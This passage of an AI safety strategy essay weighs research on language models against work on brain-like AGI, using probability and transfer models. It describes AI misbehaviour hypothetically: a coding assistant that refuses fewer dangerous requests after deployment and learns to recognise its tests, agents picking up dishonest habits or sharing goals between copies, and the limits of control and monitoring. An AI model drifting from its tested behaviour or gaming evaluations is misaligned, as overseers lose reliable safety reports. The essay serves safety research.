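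The next step is to ask whether the property that matters for safety comes with the feature, with the target or with neither. Byrnes is afraid of brain-like AGI mainly because reinforcement learning would build its motives from scratch, without any human text to imitate. Suppose a brain-like agent has a 90% chance of having motives formed this way, and any other continual learner has a 40% chance. The total chance is then

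$$0.2\times0.9+0.6\times0.4=0.42$$

More than half of that comes from systems that never become Y. On these numbers, a researcher worried about such motives should study other systems as well as brain-like agents. For example, they could compare language models trained with different amounts of reinforcement learning and look for the point at which the models stop behaving like the people they imitated.

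### When the target would arrive

Alexander bases his dates on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if the present paradigm is a years old, the chance that a successor arrives within t years is

$$\frac{t}{a+t}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was 16 years old, so the chances are 50% within 16 years and 25% within about five.

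These figures depend heavily on which past advance the rule counts from. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes models that write out their reasoning, from 2024, and the multi-layer perceptron, from 1967. Counting from 2024 gives an even chance of another advance within two years, and counting from 1967 gives an even chance within 59 years. But he gives reasons to expect the next advance sooner than the rule implies, including rapid growth in the number of AI researchers and help from AI itself.

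The rule also predicts when *some* advance of a given size will come, not whether it will be Y. If there is a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years, and a 30% chance that such a paradigm would be Y, then the chance that Y arrives as the new paradigm in that time is 7.5%. Alexander's argument is a good reply to someone who uses the need for a new paradigm to dismiss AI risk, but it gives much less support to someone who wants to move researchers to a particular design.

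How much warning researchers would get matters as much as the date. Alexander expects companies to stay with language models as long as more computing power keeps improving them. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, and then for progress to resume where it left off. Safety researchers would then see the change coming and could follow the companies.

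Byrnes expects almost no warning. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he guesses that superintelligent brain-like AI is 5 to 25 years away, though he says it could come sooner or later. But he thinks that once the new design does anything impressive, turning it into superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and two calendar years at most. A safety researcher who needs a year to learn the new field and two more to produce something useful would have to start at least a year before the design looked important, even in Byrnes's slowest case. If he is right about the warning, some people have to work on Y while it still looks irrelevant, whereas most of them can wait if Alexander is right.

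### How much present work transfers

Transfer, the share of research on one architecture that stays useful for another, is the most disputed of these quantities. Byrnes thinks language models and MuZero, a game-playing program, are wildly different from an alignment perspective. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2* that many or most of the techniques he thinks about would carry over between them. He also thinks any move to a MuZero-like design would probably be gradual, with language models as components.

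They may both be right about different techniques, because each technique assumes something different about the AI:

| Research | What it relies on | Likely transfer to a brain-like agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI control, which limits the harm that an untrusted AI can do | The AI runs on a computer that people control | High for basic restrictions, lower for monitoring |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The AI thinks in text | Low |
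| Training on human feedback | The AI already behaves acceptably most of the time | Disputed |
| Interpretability, the study of a network's internals | Researchers can keep up with changes inside the AI | Partial |
| Experiments on how bad training spreads | The AI learns from training | High for the methods, uncertain for the results |

The dispute over human feedback shows how a technique can keep its name but work differently in another architecture. Greenblatt lists training on human feedback among the techniques that transfer. Byrnes says that in language models it gently favours some habits learned from human text over others, and that developers often add a penalty to keep the model from changing much. A brain-like agent would have no such habits, so reinforcement learning would have to build all of its behaviour. Byrnes expects training that strong to teach the agent unintended ways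 of pleasing the judge.

*Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk* is more hopeful. (X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) The paper points out that many safety methods assume only that the AI learns, and that much control work assumes only that the AI is a program. Researchers could also rerun experiments on a different kind of AI. For example, they could train it on tasks with loopholes until it exploits them, then see whether it starts to misbehave elsewhere, perhaps using the same tasks as an earlier study of language models. The paper doesn't claim that every safety study could be repeated this way.

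When an experiment's results might not hold on a new system, it is reasonable to think of transfer as the work saved by reusing the experiment's design. Researchers still have to run the experiment again. If designing a study takes four months and running it takes six, reusing the design saves 40% of the work.

### A model of the choice

A simple model can combine the probability of Y with neglect and transfer. Let $r_X$ and $r_Y$ be the numbers of researchers working on X and Y, p the probability that Y is the design that matters, and τ the transfer in each direction. If Y arrives, the useful research is $r_Y+\tau r_X$. Assume logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of useful research adds the same benefit. The expected value is

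$$V=p\ln(r_Y+\tau r_X)+(1-p)\ln(r_X+\tau r_Y)$$

Differentiating gives the value of one more researcher on each design:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial r_Y}=\frac{p}{r_Y+\tau r_X}+\frac{(1-p)\tau}{r_X+\tau r_Y},\qquad
\frac{\partial V}{\partial r_X}=\frac{p\tau}{r_Y+\tau r_X}+\frac{1-p}{r_X+\tau r_Y}$$

Suppose 95 researchers work on X, 5 work on Y, and Y has a 20% chance. The 95 and 5 roughly follow Byrnes's estimate, but the 20% is arbitrary. If work on one doesn't transfer to the other, another researcher on Y adds 0.2/5 = 0.04 and another on X adds 0.8/95 = 0.0084. The researcher on Y adds 4.75 times as much because Y is a quarter as likely as X but has only one-nineteenth as many researchers.

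With 50% transfer, the 95 researchers on X already do the equivalent of 47.5 people's work on Y. Another researcher on Y now adds 0.0079 and another on X adds 0.0101, a ratio of 0.78. The two are equal when

$$\frac{p}{r_Y+\tau r_X}=\frac{1-p}{r_X+\tau r_Y}$$

With these numbers, that happens at τ = 0.2. The break-even point rises quickly with the probability of Y:

| Chance of Y | Transfer at which X and Y are equally good |
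|---|---|
| 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 64% |
| 50% | 100% |

Two people who both give Y a 20% chance can therefore reasonably choose opposite projects if one expects 10% of present work to transfer and the other expects 50%. Arguing further about whether language models will become Y wouldn't settle their disagreement.

In the model, the best split with no transfer is 80 researchers on X and 20 on Y. Moving 15 people from X to Y would achieve this and help as much as making the whole field 15% larger. Moving 45 people, to get 50 on each, would be slightly worse than moving no one, and moving 90 would do as much harm as losing 83% of the field. At 20% transfer, the present split is already the best, and moving 15 people would do slight harm.

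An average transfer rate can hide large differences between projects. Suppose half the researchers on X do control work, which transfers to Y at 70%, and the other half monitor written reasoning, which doesn't transfer at all, so the average is 35%. If work on Y also transfers to X at 35%, another control researcher adds about 44% more than another person monitoring reasoning, and about 47% more than another person on Y. On these numbers, someone monitoring reasoning who takes the convergence claim seriously should switch to control work on X rather than move to Y.

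### What the model leaves out

In the model, research is equally valuable whichever design arrives. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano says the value of alignment work depends on how much of the future we expect to lose by getting alignment wrong, and on how much extra effort would change that loss. Either could differ between X and Y. If the same proportional increase in research does three times as much good for Y as for X, the ratio at 50% transfer rises from 0.78 to 1.12, and Y becomes the better choice.

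Timing can have the opposite effect. In 2016 Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work mattered perhaps 10 times as much if AI came within 15 years as if it came later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. If Y is the later design, applying the same factor lowers the ratio with no transfer from 4.75 to about 0.48.

Logarithms also exaggerate the value of the first few researchers. If nobody works on Y and no other research transfers to it, the formula gives the first researcher infinite value, even if Y has a one-in-a-million chance. A critic could therefore invent any number of unlikely designs, and the formula would justify a full-time researcher for each. In practice, one person working alone may achieve nothing, and a design needs a plausible mechanism before anyone can study its safety.

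Researchers also differ in their skills and can change projects later. Someone who knows neuroscience may contribute far more to research on brain-like AI than to research on language models. Finally, p is fixed in the model, although research on Y may help bring Y about.

### Working on the feature instead

A researcher who expects continual learning but doubts the rest of Byrnes's picture can study continual learning itself. In the earlier illustration, the feature has an 80% chance of appearing and the whole target has a 20% chance. If the two are equally neglected, a project that needs the whole target must do four times as much good when it succeeds to match one that needs only the feature.

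*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is a good example of this kind of work. It describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then keeps updating its weights as people use it. Users sometimes object when CodeBot refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns that giving in usually pleases people, so it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it.

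Suppose CodeBot refuses 98% of dangerous requests at release, and each week of learning cuts that rate by 0.5% of its current value. After 26 weeks it refuses only 86%, while its safety report still lists 98%. A rule that requires new tests when the rate falls below 95% would apply in the seventh week, but only if somebody is measuring the rate. But a system that learns from everything may learn to recognise the tests if it is tested constantly.

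The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system can drift from the version that evaluators tested, keeping records of what it learns, and separating the parts that store safe behaviour from the parts that change. It also suggests checking directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. Nobody has developed these ideas fully. But both a language model that updates its weights and a brain-like agent would have the same problem, which is that test results may not apply once the system has changed.

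*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) treats written memories as a form of continual learning and examines how an AI's goals could change after release. An agent rewarded for results might learn dishonest habits on the job, as some salespeople do. An agent might also notice that two of its goals conflict, decide that one matters more, and remember the decision. Copies of an agent that share a memory could pass goals to each other.

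The danger depends on how the agent stores what it learns. If it stores this as text and can't move far from its tested state, people can read the text and delete the bad parts. If it changes its weights without limit, they can't reliably do either. For weight updates, the same work suggests letting the agent learn from an action only after a monitor has approved it. Continual learning could also help, because readable memories give people more to monitor and developers could quickly correct a newly discovered fault.

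Research on a feature is a safe bet only if its results hold however designers supply the feature. For example, a tool that searches memory files for dangerous instructions is useless if the agent stores everything in its weights, but knowing how long a safety test stays valid is useful wherever the agent stores its memories. *My research agenda and work* predicts that language models will acquire missing human-like abilities through several separate additions, which would let researchers study each one as it appears.

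Some problems come from the target architecture as a whole, though. Byrnes expects that developers of brain-like AI will need a reward function and that nobody will know how to write it. Research on continual learning alone won't solve that problem. If researchers studied only the features that many designs share, they would be unprepared for problems like this one.

### Giving up a safer design too early

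People can misuse a convergence claim by abandoning a relatively safe design because "it will become Y anyway". In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives a careful version of this argument against relying on language models to reach AGI safely. He doubts that they can reach AGI, but if they can, he expects them to invent the more dangerous design themselves. He also thinks developers would probably get them there by relying less on human text and more on reinforcement learning and open-ended learning, which would remove the reasons today's models aren't scheming against us.

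The last reason is the most useful because it identifies the changes that would make the design dangerous. Developers can make those changes to different degrees. A language model with fixed weights that keeps notes in a file has some continual learning and may keep most of its good behavior. Researchers should find out how much each addition reduces safety before concluding that every useful language model loses all of its safety. The same applies to other designs meant to stay safe, such as Scientist AI and AI services.

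In 2016, some of Christiano's colleagues thought that nobody could align AI built from existing methods. He replied that it's very hard to show that a problem can't be solved, because the proof has to rule out every possible solution. He added that if the problem really were unsolvable, good evidence of that would be extremely valuable, since it could persuade AI developers to choose another approach or to cooperate on slowing down. Researchers who abandon the problem without looking for that evidence lose the chance to find either a solution or a convincing warning.

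Even a temporary design can be worth making safe. If language models do most of the world's AI work for eight years before Y replaces them, alignment research on them could prevent accidents during those years. Safer models might also help researchers prepare for Y, although Byrnes doubts they will help much.

### Preparing for a design that never comes

The opposite mistake is to prepare defences for a Y that nobody ever builds, which takes researchers away from other work. If five people spend ten years on a design with a 20% chance of being built, there is an 80% chance that most of those 50 person-years are wasted, though some of the work may transfer to other designs. The work may still be a good hedge, just as insuring a house can be sensible even though most insured houses never catch fire. Byrnes rightly objects to the idea that people should prepare only for catastrophes they are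 almost certain will happen.

Following one forecast is riskier when a whole field does it. *Conceptual issues in AI safety* (2018) argues from a past paradigm change that the importance of present safety work depends on how strong the current paradigm is. The same applies to work based on a predicted paradigm. A small group can explore a neglected possibility on weaker evidence, but moving most of the field requires strong evidence for the whole predicted architecture, including the parts that the safety work depends on.

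Research on Y can also do harm by speeding its arrival. Suppose Y has a 20% chance of arriving before anyone is ready, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 10%. A research programme reduces the 50% to 48%, but its published results also help people build Y, which raises the 20% to 21%. The total risk is now 10.08%, so the programme has done slightly more harm than good.

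This risk is greatest on Byrnes's own assumptions, because if only a few person-years separate an obscure idea from superintelligence, one helpful paper could matter a great deal. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), he says people making such systems more powerful should instead work out whether anyone can use them safely. He also warns that researchers who want to replace language models often describe their work as improving "controllability" or "robustness", and that they can turn public campaigns against language models into support for their own projects. He thinks most of them sincerely believe their work makes AI safer.

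A researcher can reduce this risk by choosing problems whose solutions help people control Y more than they help people build it. Working out which reward functions would make an agent care about people is probably a better choice than working out how the cortex learns, because a developer who has the reward function still lacks the learning algorithm. But a reward function that works well could also make the agent more useful and attract investment. If a result would mainly help people build Y, the researcher can share it privately with other safety researchers or leave it unpublished.
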